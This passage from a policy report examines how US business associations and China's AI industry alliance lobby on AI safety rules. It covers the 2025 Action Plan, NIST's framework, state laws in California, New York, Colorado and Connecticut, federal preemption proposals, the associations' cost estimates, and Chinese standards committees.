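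The match is weak evidence that the Chamber changed the plan. President Trump had signed his order on removing barriers to AI in January, and Vice President Vance had warned against overregulation in Paris in February. The Chamber quoted both men in its March letter, so its agreement with the plan may show only that it had read the administration's position correctly. The match is also incomplete, because the Chamber's commission wanted an inventory of laws to find gaps that new rules might fill, while the plan called for a search for rules to revise or repeal.

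The associations' letters do not account for the plan's safety measures either. According to the House Science Committee, the plan recommended more research into how AI systems work and how to keep them under human control, a national system for evaluating AI, and stronger federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. It also recommended requiring federally funded research institutions to use screened suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar material, which could help prevent the development of biological weapons. Most of these measures give work to government agencies, and they put few new duties on AI developers, which is consistent with the associations' requests.

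### The request on regulatory barriers

On 26 September, OSTP published the request that the plan had promised, with comments due by 27 October (Federal Register, 2025). It asked which federal rules were holding AI back, so most answers were bound to be requests for relief. A group that thought protections were too weak would have had to go beyond the question to say so.

The fullest association answer is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP’s Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers subjects from bank supervision to drug labels. Business Roundtable's *Response to Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* is shorter and more general. The Action Plan came out before both, so a comparison shows how far each association wanted to go beyond what the government had already adopted:

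| Subject | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Business Roundtable | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Legal protection for people who test whether models produce child abuse material; an end to the 2023 voluntary commitments | Encourage transparency requirements for the most advanced models, including disclosure of evaluations | A government centre evaluates advanced models for national security risks |
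| Standards | Revise NIST's risk framework to fit the plan | Maintain and build on the framework | Revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion |
| Liability | Require proof of intent in discrimination claims about AI models; safe harbours for some uses in banking | Change or withdraw an FTC order against the AI company Rytr | Review FTC investigations and orders that may burden AI |

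The liability requests would weaken existing protections. Suppose a company's CV-sorting software rejects women more often than equally qualified men, though nobody intended this. Under the Chamber's proposal, an applicant would have to show that the discrimination was intentional and that the model used information about sex. The Chamber argued that statistical disparities can have harmless causes and that the threat of lawsuits would discourage accurate models. Those are reasons for courts to examine a disparity carefully, but they do not help an applicant whom a faulty model rejected by accident.

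The Chamber also asked for a safe harbour under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which would protect companies from liability if they followed set procedures. The Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, which is difficult when a model's outputs are hard to interpret. The Chamber said lenders could still meet the Act's transparency requirements through internal governance. The letter doesn't give enough detail to tell whether applicants would learn as much as they do now.

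Business Roundtable's main liability complaint concerned the FTC's order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. The FTC had found that Rytr acted unfairly because customers could use the tool to write fake reviews. Business Roundtable argued that this theory could make developers liable for fraud they neither intended nor knew about. Withdrawing the order would weaken a duty on developers to prevent misuse, but the objection to punishing a company for its customers' conduct has some merit when the product also has legitimate uses.

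Some requests would have strengthened protection, or at least made testing easier. People who test models for child abuse material risk breaking the law if the model produces it, so the Chamber asked for a narrow exemption, with oversight, to let testers find and fix the problem. It also asked for security controls designed for AI in government systems, continuous monitoring instead of one-off approvals, and more technical staff for the agencies that authorise these systems. Business Roundtable asked for a ban on intentionally deceptive imitations of a person's voice or likeness. It also opposed exemptions for small companies. Without them, any safety requirement would cover more companies.

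Business Roundtable asked for more transparency about the most advanced models than the Chamber did in its letter. It wanted disclosure of evaluation results, safety and security frameworks, and "model cards", which summarise a model's intended use and test results, but its wording leaves unclear whether a law should require this. It also cited California's law on transparency for advanced models as an example of the state laws it wanted Congress to preempt. If Congress preempted that law without passing a federal equivalent, developers would have fewer disclosure duties.

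The Chamber wanted to end the 2023 commitments, in which leading developers promised the Biden White House that they would, among other things, test models before release. It said the commitments' status had become unclear under the new administration. Restating them would also have resolved the uncertainty, but the Chamber did not propose that.

The two letters fit the pattern that Tran and colleagues found. The Chamber's letter names dozens of statutes, regulations and guidance documents. Its nine footnotes include the White House plan, a speech by the vice president, a bank's article on AI and growth, a think tank's forecast of job losses from Colorado's AI law, and the Chamber's own research, but no academic studies. Business Roundtable's letter has four footnotes, and none cites academic research. Statutes are the right evidence for a request to remove a legal obstacle, but they are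 less useful for working out how many people a rule protects. Neither letter estimates that number.

The Chamber's economic evidence is also weaker than the letter suggests. It reported that small businesses using AI grow faster than others, but growing businesses may be more willing to buy AI tools. Its survey found that most owners expect differing state laws to raise their costs, but those expectations can't establish how much a particular rule costs them.

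OSTP could not grant most of these requests on its own, because they concern rules that belong to the FTC, bank regulators, the Food and Drug Administration and others. Finding out how often the associations succeeded would require following each rule separately. On preemption, the president's December 2025 order moved in the direction both associations wanted, but Congress had not passed a national law by the time Durbin testified in June 2026.

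### Voluntary standards at NIST

Associations have taken part in NIST's AI work since the agency began writing its risk framework. In September 2021 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) asked NIST whether it treated privacy as a "characteristic" of trustworthy AI or a "principle". Such comments are technical and mostly harmless, but they also let associations help shape the vocabulary that companies and governments will later use.

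NIST published the framework in January 2023. It describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems, and no company has to follow it. That July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response and Feedback to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023) strongly supported the framework because it was voluntary and flexible.

By October 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework. The Chamber argued in a letter that the framework should fit the AI Action Plan and that state legislatures were increasingly citing it as a "de facto regulatory baseline". A voluntary standard becomes partly binding when a statute refers to it, as a recommended standard does in China. That same month, Business Roundtable called the framework strong guidance that industry supported and said NIST should keep building on it. The two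 associations share many large member companies, so they probably differed more in how they weighed the risk of state laws than in their views of the framework's content.

The Chamber's comments on a later project show how an association can try to narrow even a voluntary document. NIST had begun writing "zero drafts", early texts that it offers to standards bodies as a starting point. One covered how developers should document their models and datasets. In his comments on the outline, Richards (2025) praised its flexible template and its exceptions for security, privacy and trade secrets. He then asked NIST to use less prescriptive language and to leave out the types of algorithm a developer used, the model's size, and its hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for training.

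These changes would weaken the documentation by giving outsiders less information than NIST's outline would. Richards argued that some details are commercially sensitive and that detailed records of training data could break licence terms or help attackers. Those concerns are reasonable for some items, and the outline already had exceptions for sensitive information. He also recommended building on ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act.

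Associations give several reasons for preferring voluntary standards. Durbin told Congress that they can often address risks more effectively than "rigid mandates", because AI changes quickly and a detailed rule may soon be out of date. Business Roundtable argued that standards work better when companies, government, academics and civil society write them together. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* calls on policymakers to rely on existing laws and voluntary standards, and to add rules only where there are gaps. It cites the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to distribute non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, as a good example.

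Companies also prefer voluntary standards for reasons that associations are less likely to emphasise. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring a voluntary standard, and companies have a larger say in writing one than they would in drafting a statute. The strongest argument for voluntary standards is speed, since NIST can revise a framework without waiting for Congress. But faster revision helps the public only if companies follow the new version, and careless developers have the least reason to do so.

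Business Roundtable conceded part of this point in its October letter, writing that a lack of regulation and guidance can also hold back innovation by leaving companies uncertain about the law. It proposed that regulators explain how existing rules apply to AI, which could make current safety requirements easier to enforce without adding new ones.

Associations have also supported government testing of AI models, as long as it remains voluntary. In October 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a technology trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, organised a joint letter to congressional leaders. ITI and ARI (2024) asked Congress to establish in law and fund the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created inside NIST. They wanted the institute to research AI safety and test models before release. Five other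 business associations with technology members signed, as did the National Retail Federation, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and several AI safety groups. The US Chamber and Business Roundtable did not sign.

The letter's proposal would have advanced safety testing by giving the institute a firmer legal basis and more resources, but the letter did not ask Congress to require any company to submit a model. The signatories also had a commercial motive, since they warned that other countries might otherwise write the rules for AI.

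Congress did not pass the law in time. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its duties. According to the House Science Committee, CAISI is industry's main contact in government for AI testing, evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makes voluntary agreements with developers. The signatories kept a government body that tests models but did not get the statute they had asked for. Developers that do not want CAISI to test their models can decline to sign an agreement.

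## Have US associations blocked or reshaped state AI safety laws?

US business associations have done better at reshaping state AI laws than at blocking them. Governors in California, New York and Connecticut signed laws that associations opposed. In Colorado, a chamber of commerce proposed the working group whose draft replaced the country's first broad AI law with a narrower one. Associations also want Congress to preempt state AI laws, which it has not done.

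| Bill | What it required | What associations asked | Outcome | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, shutdown capability and outside audits for the costliest models | Rejection | Veto, September 2024 | Governor's own objections; company lobbying |
| California SB 53 | Published risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Rejection | Law, September 2025 | Governor had already refused a stricter bill |
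| New York RAISE Act | As introduced: safety evaluations, risk analyses for regulators, outside audits | Lower compliance costs, less forecasting of risks | Law, December 2025; lighter final text, March 2026 | Wish to match California; federal pressure |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Reasonable care against discrimination, yearly assessments, notices, appeals | Review, delay, narrower definitions | Delay in 2025; replacement in 2026 | Governor's doubts; federal pressure; a lawsuit |
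| Connecticut SB 5 | A broad set of AI rules | Veto | Law, 2026 | None needed, since the request failed |

These bills all reached a governor, but most state AI bills do not. According to CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and had enacted 131 by July. Associations can quietly defeat a bill in committee, but bills also die for lack of time or votes, so the low enactment rate alone is not evidence of their influence.

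### California, New York and Connecticut

SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive AI models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Business associations including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size instead of how people used them. Large developers also lobbied against it. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Times (2024), Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, publicly warned the sponsor about the bill's consequences. Nobody can separate the associations' effect from that of the other opponents.

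A year later Newsom signed SB 53. It requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), a briefing from a centrist policy group. Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association lobbied unsuccessfully against the bill. SB 53 is still weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed, because it requires neither a shutdown capability nor outside audits. The veto probably explains most of the difference, since legislators needed a text that Newsom would sign.

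New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill than SB 53. Center Forward reports that trade associations raised serious concerns about its compliance costs and the difficulty of forecasting risks. In November 2025, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that a New York bill on its way to the governor would hamper AI investment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act the next month. In March 2026 she signed an amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

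The amended act is closer to California's disclosure law and drops a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of serious harm. These changes weakened the text legislators had passed, in the direction associations wanted. But Hochul had other reasons to accept a weaker text. She signed days after President Trump's order against "onerous" state AI laws, and copying California reduces the differences between states.

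The US Chamber has since cited the RAISE Act as a reason for New York City to do less. In October 2026, Tomkowitz (2026) told the City Council on the Chamber's behalf that it should consider whether its own AI bills were necessary now that the state had acted. He opposed a proposal to require third-party validation before anyone could sell or deploy an AI system, and wanted such duties limited to high-risk uses. He supported protection for employees who report safety concerns in good faith, but not whistleblower bounties or a right for individuals to sue.

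CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5 at a committee hearing on 4 March 2026 and asked for a veto on 7 May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill anyway. CCIA's letter had warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment". That objection applies to any state AI law, so legislators could not have met it by editing the bill.

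### How Colorado replaced its 2024 law

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024. Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) summarise its main duties in *Unintended Costs*. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI helped decide matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Deployers had to assess their systems at least once a year, tell people that AI was involved, and let them appeal to a human. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the state attorney general.

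The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Polis that the bill needed a thorough review of its risks and rewards. SIIA, a software industry association, raised concerns about the burden on small and medium-sized firms in *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*. In December 2024, BSA (2024), which represents business software companies, marked up the act line by line. One edit narrowed "consequential decision" to a decision that affects a person's eligibility for a service and results in granting or denying it, or in setting its terms. A decision that only moved someone down a waiting list might then have fallen outside the law.

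In 2025, legislators shelved a bill to amend the act during the regular session, and in an August special session they only moved its start date from February to June 2026. Like the associations, TechFreedom (2025) and other free-market groups wanted more time and asked for a pause. An article from the University of Denver mentions the practical cost of implementation as well as pressure from industry and lobbyists.

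The rewrite came from a working group that Polis convened in October 2025, with members from technology companies, associations, labour and advocacy groups. According to Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law* (2026), Polis convened it on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, whose president, Loren Furman, was a member. The group held some of its meetings in private and released a draft in March 2026. Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, and it followed that draft almost exactly.

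The new law centres on disclosure. A company must tell people when automated technology makes a major decision about them, and give more information on request if the decision goes against them. It no longer has to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, carry out regular risk assessments or publish detailed descriptions of how it uses AI. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said the bill had been "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". That is a slight overstatement, because the law also provides for review by a trained person with authority to override the decision, but it is much weaker than the earlier law.

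The one significant change legislators made to the group's draft strengthened it. The draft gave companies up to 90 days to correct an alleged violation, but SB 26-189 allowed 60 days and ended this right in 2030.

On 9 April 2026, after the draft, xAI sued to block the 2024 law, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Two weeks later, the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and the state attorney general agreed the same day to suspend enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days after that. NetChoice backed the suit, but xAI was the only plaintiff.

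The suit therefore could not have shaped the content of the draft, which was already public in March. But it made the draft harder to reject, because by May anyone who preferred the 2024 law was defending one that the state could not enforce. Federal pressure had begun earlier, with Trump's December order, and Rodriguez said the new bill reflected the administration's decision to change direction on AI.

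The associations had more influence over the content. The Colorado Chamber proposed the working group, joined it and praised the result, and Rodriguez blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent. But Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, who was also in the group, testified for the bill too and said that all sides had made concessions. Governor Polis had doubted the 2024 law since he signed it, so he already wanted some changes when the Chamber asked for them.

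### Lobbying over Colorado's new rules

After the replacement passed, lobbying moved to the rules the Colorado Department of Law was writing to implement it. The US Chamber commented on 4 September 2026 and again after the department published an interim draft on 6 October.

In the October comments, Crenshaw credited the department with "constructive revisions" in response to the September round. He singled out the test for whether software "materially influenced" a decision. The law's duties apply only to such decisions. Under the interim draft, a company can show that its software did not materially influence a decision, for example because a fixed cut-off was applied consistently or because a reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw also welcomed a provision that people cannot demand correction of opinions, predictions or scores. Industry had asked for more time,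 but the department offered only to focus enforcement on egregious and intentional violations, and Crenshaw noted that this offer would not bind it later.

Other commenters may have asked for the same revisions, so this credit is weak evidence of the Chamber's influence. The Chamber's remaining demands show more clearly what it wants. The interim draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agreed with it. Suppose hiring software scores an applicant 30 out of 100 and a recruiter who has seen the score rejects her. The employer would have to produce evidence that the recruiter reached that view independently. Crenshaw argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate software. Agreement alone does prove little, but the employer knows how the recruiter decided and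 the applicant does not, so there is good reason to ask the employer for the evidence.

The Chamber also wanted people to see only the categories of data behind a score, not the score itself. It argued that competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. Under this change, the rejected applicant could not learn that she had scored 30. The Chamber also asked to exempt tools that apply fixed "if-then" criteria and to give companies 45 days instead of 15 to identify who else holds relevant data about a person. Each of these changes would weaken the interim draft.

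### The campaign for federal preemption

Fighting bills one state at a time is slow, so associations have also backed attempts to override state AI laws from Washington. These attempts differ in how many state laws they would displace and in whether federal duties would replace them:

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | New federal safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, mid-2025 | Ten-year ban on nearly all laws aimed at AI | None |
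| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal funds; no law cancelled | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress to override burdensome laws | Few, and no new regulator |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on regulating model development | Transparency, incident reports, outside verification |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ban on new duties in specified safety areas | Risk frameworks, outside audits, incident reports |
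| FRONTIER Act outline, November 2026 | More protective laws survive | Full text not yet released |

The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, explains that Senator Ted Cruz's version covered all state and local AI laws and omitted an earlier exemption for criminal laws. Cruz later tied the ban to federal broadband money, which the Center estimated probably put a $42.5 billion programme at stake. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once his proposal had no chance.

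Supporters of the moratorium tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. S&P Global (2025) listed the Chamber of Commerce among those backing a moratorium through either that bill or an executive order. Negotiators left it out of the bill, and Trump signed his order on 11 December.

The order has had less effect than its wording suggests. It threatens to withhold broadband funds, but this depends on a Commerce Department assessment of which state laws are onerous, and the department had not published one by June 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. The Federal Trade Commission had also missed its deadline. Center Forward reports that 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed a full block on state AI regulation. By June, states were regulating AI more than before the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Future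 of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Illinois legislators passed a bill on the safety of the most advanced models.

In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA president Matt Schruers said the framework underscored the urgency of American leadership in AI. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said preemption was the framework's only tough and binding provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026). The article also reported that lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI work in the last quarter of 2025.

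In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a draft Great American AI Act that paired preemption of state laws with new federal duties on the largest developers. It left alone state laws of general application and state rules on how companies use AI, so Colorado's law would have survived. But it would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". A safety group said the plan did too little about dangerous AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

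Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), these developers would have to publish model cards, follow risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with duties varying by size. The July text barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" left it open to argument whether the bar applied to laws already in force, such as SB 53.

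On 19 November Trahan released an outline that turns this ban into floor preemption. If the federal law gave developers ten days to report a serious incident and a state gave them three, a ban on state duties could void the state's deadline. A floor would keep it and add the ten-day rule in states that have none. Associations that wanted a single set of rules would get new federal duties while stricter state laws survived. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the bill in July.

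The November elections gave Democrats a majority in the next House. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any AI law must still survive a presidential veto, and the administration favours light regulation. Associations can therefore hope to stop a bill they dislike even if they cannot get one they want passed. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

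### Testing the cost estimates

Associations use large economic estimates to argue for preemption. CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035. Of this, $39 billion would come from cheaper federal contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue as AI raised economic output.

The revenue figure starts from a projection by Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, that AI will make the economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035. CCIA applied the historical ratio of federal revenue to output, 17.3 per cent. For 2035, the calculation is:

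1.5% × $43.9 trillion ≈ $659 billion of extra output

$659 billion × 17.3% ≈ $114 billion of extra revenue

Adding up the years from 2026 to 2035 gives $561 billion. But Arnon's 1.5 per cent is the difference between an economy with AI and one without any AI, and Arnon's model has no term for state regulation. CCIA credits the whole difference to preemption, which assumes that American companies would gain nothing from AI unless Congress overrode the states.

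A proper estimate would count only the part of the gain that state laws would prevent. If they prevented a tenth of it, CCIA's method would give about $56 billion in revenue. Nobody has established the actual share, which could be smaller or larger. CCIA called its figure conservative because it used the lowest of several forecasts of AI's total effect, but it mainly needed to estimate how much of that effect state laws would prevent.

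Arnon's very preliminary estimate is that AI as a whole could cut federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, well below the $561 billion that CCIA attributes to preemption alone. Part of the gap may come from the tax ratio. According to a Brookings working paper, AI could shift income from labour to capital and lower average tax rates, while longer lives and displaced workers could raise spending.

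The $39 billion in contract savings assumes that preemption would raise AI use at professional services firms by 20 per cent, a figure CCIA does not explain. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put total savings at up to $269 billion. Between the two estimates, the contract savings fell from $65 billion to $39 billion, while the revenue gain rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. The increase came from a different method and different growth forecasts, not from new evidence about what state laws cost.

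The US Chamber's estimate starts with Colorado. Crenshaw and Richards cite a finding by the Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise research group, that the 2024 law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. The finding comes from a study by Young and colleagues, who assumed rather than measured the law's cost. They used an economic model to estimate the effect of a 1 per cent rise in production costs in six industries. They chose 1 per cent partly because they had little data and partly to show that even a small increase could do harm. If the true increase were 0.1 per cent, the losses would be roughly a tenth as large.

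The Chamber then used the same type of model for the whole country. It found that 92,000 jobs could disappear if small businesses slowed their AI investment by 0.17 per cent, and up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP if productivity fell by 1 per cent. The larger job figure is nearly eight times the smaller, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption. Crenshaw and Richards describe the result as the cost of the "patchwork", yet they modelled a uniform rule, with Colorado's requirements applied nationwide. The result may indicate what strict duties would cost, but not how much companies would save if one federal law replaced many different ones.

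Young and colleagues also produced the widely repeated figure of $5.5 billion in lost GDP and about 30,000 lost jobs. They drew on research on the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, which found that the average amount raised in a venture-capital deal fell by 39.6 per cent. They estimated that the same drop in Colorado venture capital would cost 764 jobs and $143 million. They reached the higher figures by cutting the whole technology sector's contribution to the state's growth by 40 per cent, although the GDPR research covered only investment deals. The Colorado Chamber's website carries a critic's article with the higher figures, the Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026).

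The study also mostly leaves out the law's effects on consumers. Its totals exclude people who keep a job or a loan because a company caught a biased system.

### Conflicting duties and missing protections

Differences between state laws impose costs on firms, even though the estimates of those costs are weak. CCIA describes a firm that has to certify one model for California and another for New York, or whose offices in different states cannot share a tool. Legal advice costs a small firm more per employee than a large one. In the Chamber's survey, a third of small businesses said they would cut back on AI if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California, though owners may behave differently once such rules apply to them.

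Crenshaw and Richards say that the strictest state's law effectively binds a business that operates nationwide. If so, the business can usually comply everywhere by meeting that state's standard. This is expensive and lets one state's legislature set terms for the others, but it is not a conflict between state laws, where obeying one means breaking another. Neither the Chamber's article nor CCIA's two estimates identifies such a conflict.

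The small-firm argument also applies to some laws more than others. Colorado's law covers businesses that deploy AI, many of them small, although the 2024 version had exceptions for small businesses. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act target developers of the most advanced models, and those developers can afford lawyers, so protecting small firms is not a reason to override these laws.

Critics reply that preempting state laws without creating federal duties would remove protection. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, California developers would have had no duty to report safety incidents, because no federal law requires it. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

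Associations answer that general laws would still apply. Crenshaw and Richards want states to keep enforcing their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws. Those laws mostly punish harm after it happens and do not require developers to test models or disclose the results. The Chamber has also asked that discrimination claims require proof of intent, which would weaken one of the protections it relies on in this argument.

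## How do industry alliances and chambers shape AI rules in China?

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) works from inside a state institution, the industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which also drafts standards, tests AI models and publishes policy research. The alliance therefore carries government policy to companies as well as companies' views to government. American associations, by contrast, publish their letters and often campaign openly against the governments they write to.

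This makes influence harder to trace than in Brussels or Washington. If the AIIA issues a code and a regulation later repeats it, companies may have persuaded the regulator, or the regulator may have used the alliance to try out a rule it already wanted.

### Who speaks for business

The AIIA had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups by February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). In 2025 it held 223 events and published 58 technical specifications. Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry, chairs the alliance's strategic committee, and one of the committee's vice-chairs comes from the state-owned operator China Mobile. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, was also the alliance's secretary general in 2025, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site.

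At the February meeting, an official from the industry ministry (MIIT) listed stronger industry self-regulation among its priorities. Yu then listed stronger self-discipline among the alliance's plans for the year. Streeck and Hassel describe associations whose leaders have to balance what members want against what officials will accept. The AIIA's leaders come largely from the official side, so the balance there probably favours the state. Companies still have reasons to join, because members hear early what regulators are considering and can object before a rule is final.

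Other Chinese associations cover particular industries. The National Internet Finance Association, for example, worked with CAICT on a report about compliance when using large AI models in finance. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a study of AI safety governance, describes that report's scheme for grading financial uses of AI by how independently the system acts and how much money is at risk.

State ownership also blurs the line between business and government. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and reports that central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups.

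The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China and the American Chamber of Commerce in China represent foreign companies. No ministry runs their secretariats, and they publish their members' requests under their own names, as associations do in Brussels. Their members probably care about Chinese AI rules mostly as deployers. China's rules on generative AI, in Pekingnology's translation, let the internet regulator have other institutions act against foreign services that break Chinese law. They also subject foreign investment in generative AI to separate investment rules. A European carmaker is therefore more likely to ask whether its Chinese factory may use a chatbot than whether it may sell one there.

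### How policy travels in both directions

In early 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and leads on AI rules, told the AIIA to set up a committee on AI and online content, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). CAICT led the committee, which chose recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as two of its first subjects. The committee held workshops with platform companies, academics and think tanks. It drafted a pledge for companies to protect user data and respect users' choices, and asked companies for recommendations and examples of deepfake software.

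By 2020 the AIIA had turned the committee's draft requirements for news recommendation systems into a certificate. The certificate did not give companies full legal protection, but it indicated where regulation was heading and helped them sell to government buyers. The CAC issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on AI-generated media in 2022.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) says the alliance's recommendations formed the foundation of those rules. The Carnegie Endowment's earlier study more cautiously describes the committee as a chance for the CAC to learn about the technology and try out possible measures. The sequence shows that companies had a say before any draft was public, but not that they wrote the rules, since the CAC itself ordered the committee's creation.

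A clearer example of possible corporate influence involves a single company, Tencent. In May 2020 its research institute argued that the term "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term state media had never used. In January 2022 the CAC published a draft regulation that used the new term throughout and adopted Tencent's wide definition, which covered AI-generated text and image enhancement as well as face-swapping. The Carnegie Endowment could not establish how the term reached the drafters, and the CAC may already have planned a wide scope. If Tencent did influence the text, it helped to make the rule milder in tone and broader in coverage.

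Public anger can influence AI rules as much as corporate advice does. The regulation on recommendation algorithms requires platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. Advisers to the drafters told the Carnegie Endowment that this requirement came from a magazine exposé about food-delivery riders and the outcry that followed. It applied to Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled 98 per cent of the food-delivery market.

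### The standards committees

Three committees matter most for AI, and companies take part in each:

| Committee | Work | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT/TC1 | Sector standards for AI under the industry ministry | Eight working groups |
| CCSA/TC602 | Early drafts, within the China Communications Standards Association | 14 working groups; issued a call for papers in April 2026 |
| TC260 | Cybersecurity standards, including those for generative AI | Chinese AI companies among the drafters |

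The AIIA has close links to the two committees in the industry ministry's field, TC602 and TC1. SESEC reported that at the alliance's April 2026 meeting, the vice-chair of TC602 described a plan to link all three bodies in a single standard-setting chain. Two months earlier, Wei Kai, who was secretary general of TC1, had presented the AIIA's annual report as head of its general group. A company active in an AIIA working group therefore deals with some of the same people who run the ministry's committee.

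TC260 has more effect on whether a company may launch a product, because its work supports the CAC's rules. In May 2026 it issued ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications, which the World Internet Conference (2026) describes as a principles-based reference document. Its standard on generative AI safety has more force. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a developer must file a public-facing model with the CAC before launch, and the model must pass the regulator's standards.

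Chinese companies helped to write that standard. A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists its drafting organisations. The first two are state technical bodies, and the companies include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group and DeepSeek. The list does not show which organisation proposed which clause.

Article 15 of China's Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, promises foreign-invested companies equal participation in standard-setting. It is hard to tell how far committees honour this in AI, because SESEC's membership figures for TC1 do not separate Chinese from foreign members, and members of a large committee may never join the small group that drafts a standard.

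The generative AI standard also raises the question of what counts as safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials also use it for political stability. The standard, which took effect in November 2025, lists 31 risks, and China Media Project reports that violations of "core socialist values" come first. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. A set of sample questions, produced partly by a body central to drafting the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

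Some of the 31 risks match international concerns, and testing for them can protect users, but tests that stop a chatbot from discussing Taiwan's democratisation protect the government from criticism. A stricter Chinese standard may therefore add safety requirements, censorship or both, and counting its duties would not show which.

### The safety commitments of December 2024

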